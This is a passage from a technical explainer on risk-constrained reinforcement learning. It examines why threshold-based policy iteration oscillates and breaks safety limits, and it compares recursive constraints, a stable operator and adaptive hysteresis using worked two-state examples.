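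But a fixed point can break the limit even when the agent could have met it. Suppose the agent has only one action in its start state, which fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a second state. There it can take a careful action with no risk or a more rewarding one that fails with probability 0.2. With θ = 0.25, the rewarding action passes the test, so the agent takes it. The risk from the start is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is above the limit. The only action in the start state therefore doesn't pass, but the agent has to take it anyway. This policy is a fixed point, although the careful action would have lowered the risk from the start to 0.1. The limit is broken because the test in the second state doesn't include the risk of getting there.

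### What an ideal policy would have to satisfy

Lee and colleagues list four properties that the ideal policy for a threshold θ should have. In this list, a state is safe if its risk under the ideal policy is at most θ.

- Uniform optimality: in every safe state, no policy with the same or lower risk has a higher value. In every other state, no policy with the same or higher value has a lower risk.
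- Least danger elsewhere: among the policies that agree with the ideal one in the safe states, none has a lower risk in any other state.
- Monotonicity: when θ rises, the ideal policy's risk does not fall in any state, and its value does not fall in any state that is safe under the higher threshold.
- Fixed point: T_θ returns the ideal policy unchanged.

They include the last property because dynamic programming and reinforcement learning cannot converge without it. It conflicts with uniform optimality. Uniform optimality implies only that, in a safe state s, the ideal policy's action has the highest value among the actions whose risk is at most P(s), the policy's own risk in s. A fixed point must have the best action among all those with a risk up to θ. Since P(s) ≤ θ, this second set contains the first and may also include an action with a higher value that raises the risk. If it does,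 the operator switches to that action.

In the two-state example, the other three properties are compatible. A planner can satisfy them for every threshold by choosing always R when θ is below 0.886 and always L otherwise. At θ = 0.85, always L is ruled out because its risk in s1 is above θ and R would lower it. The ideal policy is therefore always R, whose risk in s1 is 0.588. Uniform optimality requires comparing R only with actions whose risk is at most 0.588, which excludes L. The operator also allows L, whose risk is 0.824, because this is below θ, and it switches to L. Lee and colleagues conclude that the set of allowed actions has to be more conservative. They propose recursive constraints, which require an action to pass every earlier test as well as the current one.

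### No policy is best from both states

The requirement to do well in every state causes another difficulty. If the threshold applies only to the start state, the policy with the highest value within the limit can depend on which state that is, as in the two-state example:

| Policy | Risk from s1 | Value from s1 | Risk from s2 | Value from s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always L | 0.886 | −1.585 | 0.620 | −2.054 |
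| always R | 0.588 | −2.985 | 0.412 | −2.985 |

With θ = 0.85, the policy "always R" is the best from s1 because it is the only one that meets the limit there. From s2, both policies meet the limit, and "always L" has the higher value. These are the only two memoryless deterministic policies, so no such policy solves the problem from both states. This completes the proof in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*.

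The risk of always L differs between the states because an agent starting in s2 has a 30% chance of reaching the goal before it has to choose an action. The policy's risk is therefore 0.620 from s2, but it rises to 0.886 if the agent arrives in s1, where it no longer has that chance. A plan that meets the limit at the start can thus exceed it later in the episode.

The difference between the two states' best policies does not cause the oscillation. That difference exists for every θ from 0.620 up to 0.886, but the oscillation begins only at 0.824. With θ = 0.7, for example, the scheme settles on always R, although always L would be better for an agent that starts in s2. Always R is the correct answer when the limit applies in every state, and the value from s2 is lower because this requirement is stricter.

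### Naive value iteration and the cliff world

Policy iteration computes the exact risks before each change of policy. Value iteration instead updates its estimates a little at a time, but it can also oscillate. Lee and colleagues describe a naive version that stores an estimate of Q and P for every action. Each sweep finds the actions whose estimated risk is at most θ, picks a policy from them as before, and uses this policy to update all the estimates by one step.

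In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, the estimated risk of L is 0.7 plus 0.3 times the estimated risk of s2, so L is allowed as long as the estimate for s2 is at most 0.5. While L is allowed, the agent takes it and the estimate for s2 climbs towards 0.620. Soon after the estimate rises above 0.5, L is no longer allowed, and the estimate falls towards 0.412 until L is allowed again. More sweeps cannot end this cycle, because each policy moves the estimate to a value at which the other policy is chosen.

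The algorithm's own risk estimate cannot reveal a violation either. At the end, the planner picks each action from those with an estimated risk of at most θ, if there are any. If the final policy is "always L", its estimated risk is therefore at most 0.85, while its true risk is 0.886.

Lee and colleagues observed such a gap in a cliff world, which has the same states as the two-state example but lets the agent try to move left, right, up or down in both s1 and s2. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.5 and otherwise in a random direction. They ran 50 sweeps of naive value iteration for thresholds ranging from 0 to 1, and compared the algorithm's estimates with the true risks and values of the final policies.

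For a wide range of thresholds around 0.8, the estimated risk was within the limit but the true risk was above it. The values did not converge, and the errors varied erratically from one threshold to the next, depending on which policy the algorithm had reached when it stopped. In their slides, Lee and colleagues place the instability and the violations between about 0.7 and 0.9. Neither occurred with recursive constraints.

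### Deep Constrained Q-learning

The naive scheme resembles methods proposed for practical use. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) adds a restriction on actions to Q-learning, which learns action values from observed steps. When an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s', ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s,a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s',a'), where the maximum is over all actions a' in s'. Deep Constrained Q-learning takes the maximum only over the actions in s' that satisfy the constraints.

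A small tree shows why it isn't enough to filter actions after learning. The most rewarding path is worth 3 but passes through an unsafe state. The same branch also has a safe path worth 1, and another branch has a safe path worth 2. An agent that learned without the constraint enters the first branch to get the reward of 3, but the filter blocks the unsafe path and the agent ends up with 1. An agent that learned with the restricted maximum chooses the path worth 2 from the start.

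If a constraint depends only on the current state and the next action, the set of allowed actions in each state is fixed and the agent faces an ordinary MDP. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) applies the restricted update to this kind of constraint when learning from demonstrations, and the claim that the update finds the optimal action values is sound in that setting.

Kalweit and colleagues also allow constraints on the next H steps. They sum a signal over these steps without discounting, assuming the agent follows its current target policy, so the constraints depend on that policy. If the signal is 1 on entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the expected sum is the horizon-bounded risk, and the restriction becomes a current-policy threshold. A finite horizon doesn't prevent the oscillation. In the two-state example with H = 5, the risk of L is 0.794 under always R and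 0.878 under always L, so exact policy iteration with θ = 0.85 still switches back and forth.

This contradicts a theorem in *Deep Constrained Q-learning* that policy iteration with such constraints converges to the optimal deterministic policy. The proof begins with the claim that the value of the current policy is at most the highest action value among the allowed actions. This is true if the current policy's own action is allowed, but that action passed its test under the previous policy and may fail under the current one. In the two-state example with an unlimited horizon, always taking L has a value of −1.585 in s1. Once L fails the test, only R is allowed, and its action value is −2.366, so the claim is false.

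The proof counts an action as allowed only if no violations follow within the horizon. With a threshold of zero and an unlimited horizon, the argument holds. An action is then allowed only if all its possible next states have zero risk under the current policy. The new policy therefore moves only between such states, so it is also safe, and every action that was allowed before is allowed again. The allowed sets can only grow, and because they are finite, they eventually stop changing. With a positive threshold, an action that was allowed once can be disallowed later, as L is.

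*Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) describes another method in which the set of allowed actions depends on constraint values for the current policy. Its review of earlier work mentions "Two-Phase" Q-learning, which learns rewards and constraint costs together but is sensitive to noise and works only in deterministic MDPs.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar theoretical gap for agents that rank several objectives and pursue each one only up to a threshold. The Bellman optimality equation does not hold in this setting, so thresholded Q-learning lacks the guarantees of standard Q-learning.

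### How learning can hide the fault

In a larger version of the tree, Kalweit and colleagues' method needed 25% fewer samples than Q-learning with an infinite penalty when there was one distracting branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. The tree has no loops and its unsafe states are fixed, so the method could not have oscillated there.

Their main experiment simulated a motorway with 20 to 80 vehicles. The agent tried to drive at a desired speed by staying in its lane or moving left or right. It had to change lanes safely, keep right where possible and make at most two lane changes in ten seconds. Only the limit on lane changes depended on the current policy. Over ten training runs, only their method satisfied all the constraints at every time step, and its agent also drove fast. An agent that filtered its actions only after learning never left its initial lane.

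These results are good evidence for the method in this task, but they provide little evidence about whether it converges in general. The motorway agent learned from a fixed batch of 500,000 recorded steps, so changes in its policy did not affect its data. It also computed its learning targets with a slowly moving average of its networks, which smooths out sudden changes.

In the two-state example, such smoothing can hide the oscillation. Suppose each sweep of naive value iteration moves the estimates only a tiny fraction of the way towards their new values. With θ = 0.85, the estimated risk of L then stays very close to 0.85, and a plot of it would suggest that learning has converged, even though the policy keeps switching and chooses L in about a third of the sweeps. These estimates correspond to an agent that picks L at random a third of the time, with a total risk of about 0.71 from s1.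 But the planner returns whichever deterministic policy it has when it stops, and in about a third of cases that policy always chooses L, with a risk of 0.886.

Across several training runs, this would look like ordinary random variation. Lee and colleagues warn that well-chosen learning settings can hide the instability in this way, especially when a neural network or other method approximates the values, because people then don't expect exact convergence. They add that the examples in earlier work, including that of Kalweit and colleagues, did not reveal the problem. A planner that knows the MDP can detect a violation by recomputing the final policy's risk instead of relying on estimates from training.

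### Separating the risk estimate from the policy

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the same circular dependence for an agent facing an adversarial disturbance. A safety value limits the task value the agent can accumulate. The safety value depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the combined value of safety and reward. The paper proves that the estimates of the safety value and the combined value each converge if the other stays fixed. It has no proof that they converge together, because a tiny change in the combined value can change the best action and make the safety value jump.

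They respond by adapting the safety value quickly to the current policy while changing the combined value slowly, and they prove that this process converges to a set of solutions. Different speeds alone would not stop the naive scheme from oscillating. Policy iteration computes each policy's risk exactly before changing the policy, which is the extreme case of fast risk estimation, and it still oscillates in the two-state example.

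A planner can also avoid this circular dependence by judging actions under a separate policy. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and lets the agent take an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is low enough. Once the backup policy has converged, a fixed threshold gives fixed sets of allowed actions, and learning can converge as in an ordinary MDP. As with any minimal-risk threshold, the allowed risks can still add up to more than the limit. In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, L is allowed at every visit because its risk is 0.824, so the agent settles on always taking L and fails with probability 0.886. *RECREG* therefore gives each step a smaller limit, chosen so that the sum stays within the limit for the whole episode.

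## Recursive constraints, which keep every earlier restriction

Policy iteration with a current-policy threshold oscillates in the two-state example because the results of one round don't carry over to the next. Lee and colleagues proposed recursive constraints, which make each rejection permanent, so an action stays allowed only if it has passed the test in every round so far. Work on partially observed problems uses a similar name for a different kind of constraint, one that must hold after every possible history.

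### A test with a memory

Let π_i be the policy that round i evaluates, and let C_i(s,a) be 1 if action a is still allowed in state s after that round and 0 if it is not. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* defines the test as follows:

C_1(s,a) = 1 if P^{π_1}(s,a) ≤ θ

C_i(s,a) = 1 if P^{π_i}(s,a) ≤ θ and C_{i−1}(s,a) = 1

Otherwise, the value is 0. An action therefore stays allowed as long as the highest risk found for it in any round is at most θ. The rest of the naive scheme is unchanged.

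In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, this is enough to stop the oscillation:

| Round | Policy evaluated | Risk of L | L passes in this round | L still allowed | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always R | 0.824 | yes | yes | always L |
| 2 | always L | 0.886 | no | no | always R |
| 3 | always R | 0.824 | yes | no | always R |

R passes every time, and nothing changes from round 3 on. If the planner starts from the policy "always L" instead, it rejects L in round 1 and reaches the same policy.

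The method tries L for one round, which shows that always taking L is too risky. This does no harm when a planner computes the risks from a known model. But an agent that had to follow each policy in the real environment to measure its risk would have a 0.886 probability of failure in that round.

In any finite MDP, the sets of allowed actions eventually stop changing, because they can only shrink and there are finitely many actions to remove. If every state keeps at least one allowed action, the rounds after the last removal are ordinary policy iteration in a smaller MDP, so they converge. The final policy's actions then pass the test under that policy, so the policy's risk is at most θ in every state.

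### Bans that outlast their cause

Permanent bans can remove harmless actions. Suppose the agent in state s can take action b, which leads to the goal for a small reward, or action a, which leads to state s'. In s' it can take r, which is certain to fail, or c, which reaches the goal safely for a larger reward. The best safe plan is a followed by c.

If the starting policy takes r in s', full evaluation assigns a risk of 1 to both r and a, because r follows a. Both actions fail the test for every θ below 1, so the next policy takes b in s and c in s'. In round 2 the risk of a is 0, since c now follows it, but a stays banned. The scheme therefore settles on b, which earns less reward than a followed by c and is no safer.

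The naive scheme would have allowed a again in round 2 and stopped at the best plan. Recursive constraints would also have found that plan if the starting policy had taken c instead of r. The outcome thus depends on the starting policy, which the designer may have picked arbitrarily. A single bad choice can also rule out actions in much earlier states. If a corridor of ten states led to s', one evaluation would ban the step forward in all ten.

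A state can lose all its allowed actions even when a safe policy exists. In the two-state example, this happens to s1 when θ = 0.7 and the planner starts from the policy that always takes L. The loss is harmless here because an agent with no allowed action takes the least risky one, which is always R. But a reader who sees the empty set could wrongly conclude that the agent cannot meet the limit in s1.

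Lee and colleagues were more concerned about inaccurate estimates. Value iteration and most learning methods check actions against the threshold before their risk estimates are accurate. These estimates usually start as random numbers, and a ban based on them would also be permanent. For example, if every action's initial risk estimate were 0.9, a threshold of 0.85 would remove every action before the first update.

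### From rounds to growing horizons

Recursive constraints carry restrictions over from one horizon to the next, instead of from one round to the next. The first test measures risk over one step, the second over two, and so on up to a horizon N that the designer chooses. The one-step risk doesn't depend on any policy, so the first test uses exact values.

*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* writes the estimate for horizon n as an approximation, P̂_n(s,a). At horizon 1, P̂_1(s,a) is the exact one-step risk, and the action is allowed if this is at most θ. For each longer horizon,

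P̂_n(s,a) = Σ T(s' | s, a) P̂_{n−1}(s', π_{n−1}(s'))

C_n(s,a) = 1 if P̂_n(s,a) ≤ θ and C_{n−1}(s,a) = 1

As before, unsafe states count as 1 and all other terminal states as 0. The policy π_n earns the highest expected reward among policies that take an allowed action whenever the state has one and otherwise take an action with the lowest P̂_n. If two allowed actions are equally rewarding, the agent takes the one with the lower estimated risk. If no action is allowed and two are tied for the lowest risk, it takes the more rewarding one.

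The horizon applies only to the risk, and the planner still counts rewards over the whole episode. After planning, the agent uses the single policy π_N at every step, however long the episode lasts.

This order of calculation removes the circular dependence behind the oscillation, because the estimates for horizon n depend on π_{n−1}, which is already fixed before π_n is calculated. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial-Time* (2024) breaks a similar dependence by adding to each state the value that the agent must still achieve from there. Each action then also sets the required values for the next states. This makes dynamic programming possible, but the number of actions grows exponentially, and choosing among them becomes as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit.

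In the example with s and s', the change of order keeps the harmless action a allowed. At horizon 1, r has a risk of 1 and a has a risk of 0, so only r fails the test. The policy π_1 must then take c in s'. At horizon 2, the estimated risk of a is based on c being taken next, so it is again 0, and a remains allowed at every longer horizon.

More generally, an action can fail at horizon n only if it might lead straight to an unsafe state or to a state that had no allowed action at horizon n−1. In any other state, either the episode has ended safely or π_{n−1} takes an action with an estimate of at most θ. If the action can lead only to such states, its own estimate is an average of numbers no greater than θ, so it cannot exceed θ. The version based on rounds does not guarantee this, because it evaluates a policy whose actions have not yet passed a test under that policy.

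### The algorithm, line by line

Lee and colleagues built these tests into value iteration in 2021. Their algorithm keeps a separate table of action values Q_n and of risk estimates P̂_n for every horizon n. It needs to know the transition probabilities, and it runs as follows:

1. Set P̂_1 to the exact one-step risks. Fill the other tables with any starting values, except for terminal states, whose risks and rewards are known.
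2. Begin a sweep with every action allowed in every state.
3. For horizon n, starting at n = 1, remove the actions with P̂_n(s,a) above θ. Actions that failed at a shorter horizon in this sweep stay out.
4. In each state, pick the remaining action with the highest Q_n, or the action with the lowest P̂_n if none remains.
5. Update Q_n by one step under the policy from line 4.
6. If n is less than N, use the same policy to compute P̂_{n+1} from P̂_n. Then return to line 3 with the next horizon.
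7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 for a chosen number of sweeps.
8. Allow every action once more, apply the tests for all N horizons, and pick the final policy using Q_N and P̂_N.

Line 2 makes the method tolerant of bad early estimates by restoring the full action sets at the start of each sweep. Within a sweep, restrictions carry over from each horizon to the next. In the first sweeps the action values are still poor, so line 4 may pick the wrong policy and the tests may then remove the wrong actions, but those removals last only until the sweep ends.

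For a fixed N, the errors disappear one horizon at a time. The table P̂_1 is exact from the start, so the allowed sets for horizon 1, and the actions chosen in states with no allowed action, stay the same between sweeps. Q_1 therefore converges as in an ordinary MDP. Once the policy for horizon 1 stops changing, P̂_2 is correct from then on, so Q_2 can converge, and so on up to N. Only ties between equally good actions could keep a policy switching.

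The version in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* finishes each horizon before it starts the next. It needs to store estimates for only one horizon at a time and doesn't have to redo later horizons whenever an earlier policy changes. The risk estimates and allowed sets stay fixed while the planner works on a horizon, so it can use any standard reinforcement learning method to find the most rewarding policy for that horizon.

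Both versions save time by reusing old estimates. To find the true n-step risk of π_{n−1}, a planner would have to start from the one-step risk and work up to n steps under that policy, which takes n−1 updates of the whole table. Across all horizons up to N = 15, this adds up to 105 updates. Reusing the estimates from the previous horizon takes only 14, but those estimates assume that the agent follows older policies later in the episode.

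### The two-state example, horizon by horizon

With θ = 0.85, the formulas give the following results for state s1:

| Horizon n | Estimate for L | Estimate for R | L still allowed | Policy π_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.700 | 0.300 | yes | always L |
| 3 and 4 | 0.847 | 0.643 | yes | always L |
| 5 and 6 | 0.878 | 0.715 | no | always R |
| 7 and 8 | 0.8502 | 0.650 | no | always R |
| 9 and 10 | 0.837 | 0.619 | no | always R |
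| 15 | 0.825 | 0.592 | no | always R |

The numbers change only at odd horizons because a return to s1 takes two moves. The estimated risk of L rises until it exceeds the threshold at horizon 5. It then falls, because the agent now takes R on its later visits, and from horizon 9 it is below the threshold again. Without a record of earlier restrictions, the planner would allow L again at that point and the oscillation would resume.

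The estimate of 0.592 for R at horizon 15 is slightly too high. The true risk of always taking R is 0.586 within 15 moves and 0.588 without a time limit. The estimate assumes that the agent takes R for the first 11 moves and then follows the policies for horizons 4 to 1, which take L.

If N is 4 or less, the final policy always takes L. Its risk within four moves is 0.847, which meets the horizon-bounded limit, but its total risk is 0.886. The allowed sets stay the same for four horizons in a row before L is excluded, so a planner that stopped when the sets first repeated would stop too early. As θ approaches 0.886 from below, the horizon needed to exclude L grows without bound. At θ = 0.8859, L is excluded only at horizon 11.

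### When the estimate is too low

*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* describes P̂_n as an estimate that "typically over-approximates" the risk of the current policy. The paper's reason is that each policy has no more actions to choose from than the one before, so it is typically at least as cautious. The paper does not prove that the final policy meets the limit. The bounds and counterexamples below are derived from the formulas, not taken from published results.

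Applying the formula for P̂_n repeatedly shows that it gives the exact probability of failing within n steps if the agent takes action a first, then follows π_{n−1} for one step, π_{n−2} for the next, and so on down to π_1. But the agent that the planner releases follows π_N at every step, which is not guaranteed to be safer.

The plan and the policy can differ because the planner maximises reward again at every horizon. When the most rewarding action in a state is excluded, the agent takes the next most rewarding one, which may be more dangerous in the short run. Suppose θ = 0.25 and the agent starts in s. It can stop there safely for a small reward or continue. Continuing fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to t. In t, the most rewarding action, g, leads to a state where the next move is certain to fail. The next most rewarding action, h, fails immediately with probability 0.2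 and otherwise reaches the goal.

At horizon 1, both actions in t pass the test, so π_1 takes g. At horizon 2, g has an estimated risk of 1 and fails the test, so π_2 takes h. But the estimated risk of going on from s is still 0.1, because it is computed as if the agent follows π_1 in t, and g causes no failure in the one move that remains. Going on therefore passes the test, and the most rewarding policy is to go on from s and then take h. With N = 2, the agent fails within two moves with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which exceeds the limit.

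A third horizon corrects the error, since the estimate for continuing rises to 0.28 and the agent stops in s. Re-evaluating every policy instead of reusing old estimates would not have helped at N = 2, because the test at horizon 2 evaluates π_1, while the agent follows π_2.

### What holds when the policy stops changing

A firm guarantee is available if the policy settles. Suppose that from horizon M on, the planner finds the same policy π every time. After k more horizons, the estimate for π's action in state s has two parts:

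P̂_{M+k}(s, π(s)) = P^π(s; k) + remainder

The term P^π(s; k) is the true risk of π within k steps. The remainder, which cannot be negative, covers the episodes still running after k steps and weights each by the estimate from horizon M for the state it has reached. In any state that keeps an allowed action, the left-hand side is at most θ at every horizon, so P^π(s; k) is at most θ for every k. The total risk P^π(s) is the limit of P^π(s; k) as k grows, so it is also at most θ.

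If π ends the episode with probability 1, the remainder shrinks to 0 and the estimates converge to the true risks. If the agent can loop forever, the estimates may stay too high, but the bound still holds.

The sets of allowed actions must settle, for the same reason as in the version based on rounds, but the policy may not. In 2021, Lee and colleagues inferred that the policy also converges, because once the sets settle, planning becomes ordinary planning with fewer actions. The journal paper says only that the sets settle. The inference is sound if every state keeps an allowed action and the planner breaks ties consistently. But in a state with no allowed action, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, and those estimates can keep changing.

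Two states are enough for a counterexample. Let θ = 0.26, let the discount factor be 0.95, and give the agent these choices:

| State | Action | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | α | 0 | v with probability 0.5, otherwise the goal |
| u | β | 1 | the goal |
| v | x | 10 | failure with probability 0.4, otherwise u |
| v | y | 0 | failure with probability 0.5, otherwise the goal |

Both actions in v fail the test at horizon 1, so in v the agent always takes whichever seems less risky. If that is x, the best action in u is α, because it gives an even chance of a reward of 10. But taking α makes it dangerous to return to u, which raises the estimated risk of x above 0.5, so the agent switches to y in v. With y in v, α yields no reward, so the agent takes β in u. Returning to u is then safe, the estimated risk of x falls to 0.4, and the agent switches back to x.

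From horizon 2 on, the planner chooses α and x at every even horizon and β and y at every odd one. The estimated risk of α never exceeds 0.25, so both actions in u stay allowed at every horizon. But the policy with α and x has a true risk of 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.571 from v and half that, 0.286, from u. A planner that stops at an even N, however large, therefore returns a policy that breaks the limit in a state with allowed actions, even though β has no risk.

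The estimate of 0.25 is too low because it is based on the agent taking y when it next reaches v, whereas the agent actually takes x. The shortcut causes this error, since a planner that evaluated each policy afresh would reject α by horizon 7. A planner that uses the shortcut can still detect the problem by calculating the true risk of the final policy, or by checking whether horizons N and N+1 give the same policy.

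### Safe but not optimal

Even when the method converges, the resulting policy may not be the best safe one. Growing the horizon gradually prevents some unnecessary bans, but *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* notes that an action banned at a short horizon stays banned even if it later becomes safe. This can happen when the action's risk comes from a later choice that the planner has not yet ruled out.

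Suppose again that a leads from s to s', but now fails with probability 0.1 on the way, while b reaches the goal safely for a small reward. In s', action c is safe and fairly rewarding. Action r is more rewarding but leads into a passage of two moves, each of which fails with probability 0.2. With θ = 0.25, the estimates are:

| Horizon | Estimate for r | Estimate for a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
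| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.1 |

At horizon 3, both actions exceed the threshold. The estimate for a is 0.28 because it is still calculated with r as the next action, since r met the threshold at horizon 2. At horizon 4, the agent takes c in s' and the estimate for a returns to 0.1, but a stays banned, so the agent has to take b.

A stricter limit gives a better result in this example. With θ = 0.15, r already fails at horizon 2, before its risk enters the estimate for a. The estimated risk of a then stays at 0.1 at every horizon, and the agent takes a followed by c. Raising θ from 0.15 to 0.25 lowers both the agent's risk and its reward from s. This violates monotonicity, one of the four properties that Lee and colleagues want from an ideal policy. A designer who relaxes the limit to improve performance may worsen it instead.

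### Results in the cliff world

Lee and colleagues tested recursive constraints in the same cliff world as naive value iteration, with 15 sweeps and a horizon of 15. The final policy's estimated risk and value matched its true risk and value. The violations and erratic jumps seen with naive value iteration disappeared.

Naive value iteration ran for 50 sweeps in this comparison. The method with recursive constraints updated its action values 225 times, because each of its sweeps goes through all 15 horizons. The extra updates do not explain its advantage, since more sweeps do not stop naive value iteration from oscillating.

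The test supports the method in a small environment with known transition probabilities. The cliff world has only two ordinary states, so bans have little room to accumulate along a path. Lee and colleagues described the solutions as apparently stable and converged, and left model-free learning and function approximation to future work. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, their later paper on the problem, introduces a stable operator and a heuristic called adaptive hysteresis. The stable operator has a convergence proof but gives more cautious policies than recursive constraints. Adaptive hysteresis gives less cautious policies and responds more predictably to changes in θ.

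## Local conditions that guarantee a bound on total risk

Recursive constraints stop the oscillation in the two-state example, but no proof shows that the final policy always meets the limit. Another way to prevent oscillation is to compare each action's risk with the current policy's risk in the same state, instead of with θ. If no new action is riskier, the planner can change its choices in many states at once without raising the total risk anywhere.

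### The comparison lemma

Let π be the old policy and π' the new one. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* proves a lemma with the following special case:

If P^π(s, π'(s)) ≤ P^π(s) in every state s, then P^π'(s) ≤ P^π(s) in every state s.

The condition is local because it concerns one new action followed by the old policy π, so the planner can check it with the risks it has already computed for π. The conclusion applies to an agent that follows π' for the whole episode.

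For the proof, let D(s) = P^π'(s) − P^π(s) be the change in risk. By the condition, replacing P^π(s) with P^π(s, π'(s)) makes this difference larger or leaves it the same, so

D(s) ≤ P^π'(s) − P^π(s, π'(s)) = Σ T(s' | s, π'(s)) D(s')

The equality holds because both terms start with the same action and differ only in what follows. The change D(s) is therefore at most the average of D over the next states. D is 0 in terminal states. Applying the inequality n times shows that D(s) is at most the largest value of D multiplied by the probability that the episode is still running after n steps. If episodes end with probability 1, this product shrinks to 0 as n grows, so D(s) cannot be positive.

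The test P^π(s, π'(s)) ≤ θ does not support this argument. In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, it allows the switch from R to L, although taking L once adds 0.235 to the risk in s1. The increase recurs each time the agent returns to s1, which happens with probability 0.21 after each use of L. The total increase is therefore 0.235 / (1 − 0.21) = 0.298, which raises the risk from 0.588 to 0.886. The lemma's test rejects L because even a single use raises the risk.

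### Where the proof needs episodes to end

The published proof uses termination only in its last step. Termination is unnecessary in the corresponding proof for rewards, because the factor γ^n shrinks to 0 anyway.

The special case above also holds without termination, but the proof is slightly different. Within 0 steps, the new policy's risk is at most P^π(s) in every state. If this bound holds within n steps, then the risk within n + 1 steps is at most the average of P^π over the next states. That average is P^π(s, π'(s)), which is at most P^π(s) by assumption. The bound therefore holds for every n, and also for the total risk.

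The full lemma lets a state satisfy a second condition instead of the first: P^π'(s) ≤ P^π'(s, π(s)). On the right-hand side, the agent takes the old policy's action once and then follows the new policy. Unlike the first condition, this one needs termination. Consider again the state w, where the agent can wait forever without risk or cross with a 0.4 probability of failure. Let the old policy wait and the new one cross. Waiting once and then crossing has a risk of 0.4, the same as crossing at once, so the condition holds even though the new policy has a risk of 0.4 and the old one has none.

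The second condition matters because it can be used to show that a policy is the safest. If no action in any state is less risky than the policy's own, with risk calculated under that policy, the lemma implies that no other policy is safer. In w, however, always crossing passes this check although waiting is safer.

### The stable operator

*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* builds an operator on the lemma. Like the naive scheme, it turns the current policy π into a new one, but it treats states differently depending on their current risk:

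- If P^π(s) ≤ θ, it keeps the actions with P^π(s,a) ≤ P^π(s) and picks the one with the highest Q^π(s,a). It breaks ties in favour of lower risk.
- If P^π(s) > θ, it picks the action with the lowest P^π(s,a) from all the actions in the state. It breaks ties in favour of higher reward.

Both rules satisfy the lemma's condition. The policy's current action always passes the first rule's test, and the second rule picks an action at least as safe as the current one. The risk therefore never rises in any state, so a state within the risk limit stays within it.

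The paper proves that the policy reaches a fixed point after finitely many rounds. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so only finitely many risks are possible. Since the risks never rise, they eventually stop changing. From then on, the second rule chooses among equally safe actions by reward, so the values can no longer fall in any state and eventually stop changing too.

Values can fall before the risks converge. The operator may trade reward for safety in a dangerous state, which also lowers the value of any safe state from which the agent can reach it. The paper's guarantee that values do not fall in safe states holds only if they do not fall in dangerous states.

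In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, the operator keeps "always R" because L fails the test. If it starts from "always L", whose risk is above θ, it switches to the less risky R and stays there.

### What the stable operator leaves unused

The operator fully guarantees one of the four properties that Lee and colleagues want from an ideal policy, which is that the states above the limit are as safe as the choices in the other states permit. This guarantee relies on termination. With θ = 0.3 in state w, the operator would keep crossing if crossing earned more, since waiting once before crossing is no safer. The final policy is also a fixed point, but of the stable operator rather than the naive one.

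Uniform optimality holds only in part. At the fixed point, no single action that keeps the risk at or below its current level has a higher action value, but changing two actions together may still improve the policy. Suppose that in state s the agent can take b, which reaches the goal safely for a reward of 1, or a, which leads to state t without a reward. In t, action c reaches the goal safely for a reward of 5, while r earns 10 but fails with probability 0.2. With θ = 0.25, a starting policy that takes b and r does not change. In t, r earns more than c and its risk is within the limit. In s, switching from b to a would raise the risk from 0 to 0.2, because r follows a. Yet taking a and then c would also carry no risk from s, and the discounted reward would be 4.75 instead of 1.

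This example also shows why the operator is conservative. A risk of 0.2 in s would be within the limit, but the operator never lets the risk in a state rise, so it cannot use the difference between the current risk and θ. If it starts from the safest policy, θ has no effect, because every state already has its minimal risk and the operator can only choose among actions that keep it there. In the two-state example, it would stay with "always R" even at θ = 0.95, where "always L" is acceptable. If it started from "always L" at the same threshold, it would keep that policy.

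A risky starting policy can cause the opposite problem. In the earlier two-step example with θ = 0.25, the naive scheme settles on a rewarding action that brings the risk, measured from the start, to 0.28. The stable operator also keeps this action if the starting policy takes it. The operator guarantees that risk does not rise, which keeps a policy within the limit once it is there but may never bring a riskier policy down to it.

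*Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* points out that recursive constraints typically yield more reward than the stable operator, because they let the planner try action L for a round before rejecting it. The stable operator never lets the planner try an action that would raise the current risk.

### Adaptive hysteresis

To recover some of the lost reward, the journal paper relaxes the operator with a heuristic called adaptive hysteresis. Hysteresis means that a switch turns on and off at different levels. A thermostat that starts the heating at 19 degrees and stops it at 21, for instance, does not keep switching when the temperature hovers around 20. Here the switch records whether an action is allowed, and the level that applies depends on its present setting:

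- An allowed action stays allowed as long as P^π(s,a) ≤ θ.
- A blocked action becomes allowed again only if P^π(s,a) ≤ min(P^π(s), θ).

The naive scheme uses the first level. The second is the lemma's test, which is adaptive because it changes with the policy's own risk. In the two-state example with θ = 0.85, suppose L is allowed at first and the agent follows "always R". The risk of L is 0.824, which is below 0.85, so L passes and the agent switches to it. The risk of L then rises to 0.886, and the planner blocks it. When the agent returns to "always R", the risk of L falls back to 0.824, but L now has to meet a level of 0.588, so it stays blocked.

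Unlike recursive constraints, this rule can undo a ban. In the earlier example, where a was safe but the starting policy followed it with the fatal action r, recursive constraints applied to whole rounds banned a permanently. Under adaptive hysteresis, the risk of a falls to 0 once the policy replaces r with c. This equals the risk of b, which the agent takes in the meantime, so a becomes available again. But if a itself failed with probability 0.1, it would stay blocked even with θ = 0.25, because b has no risk.

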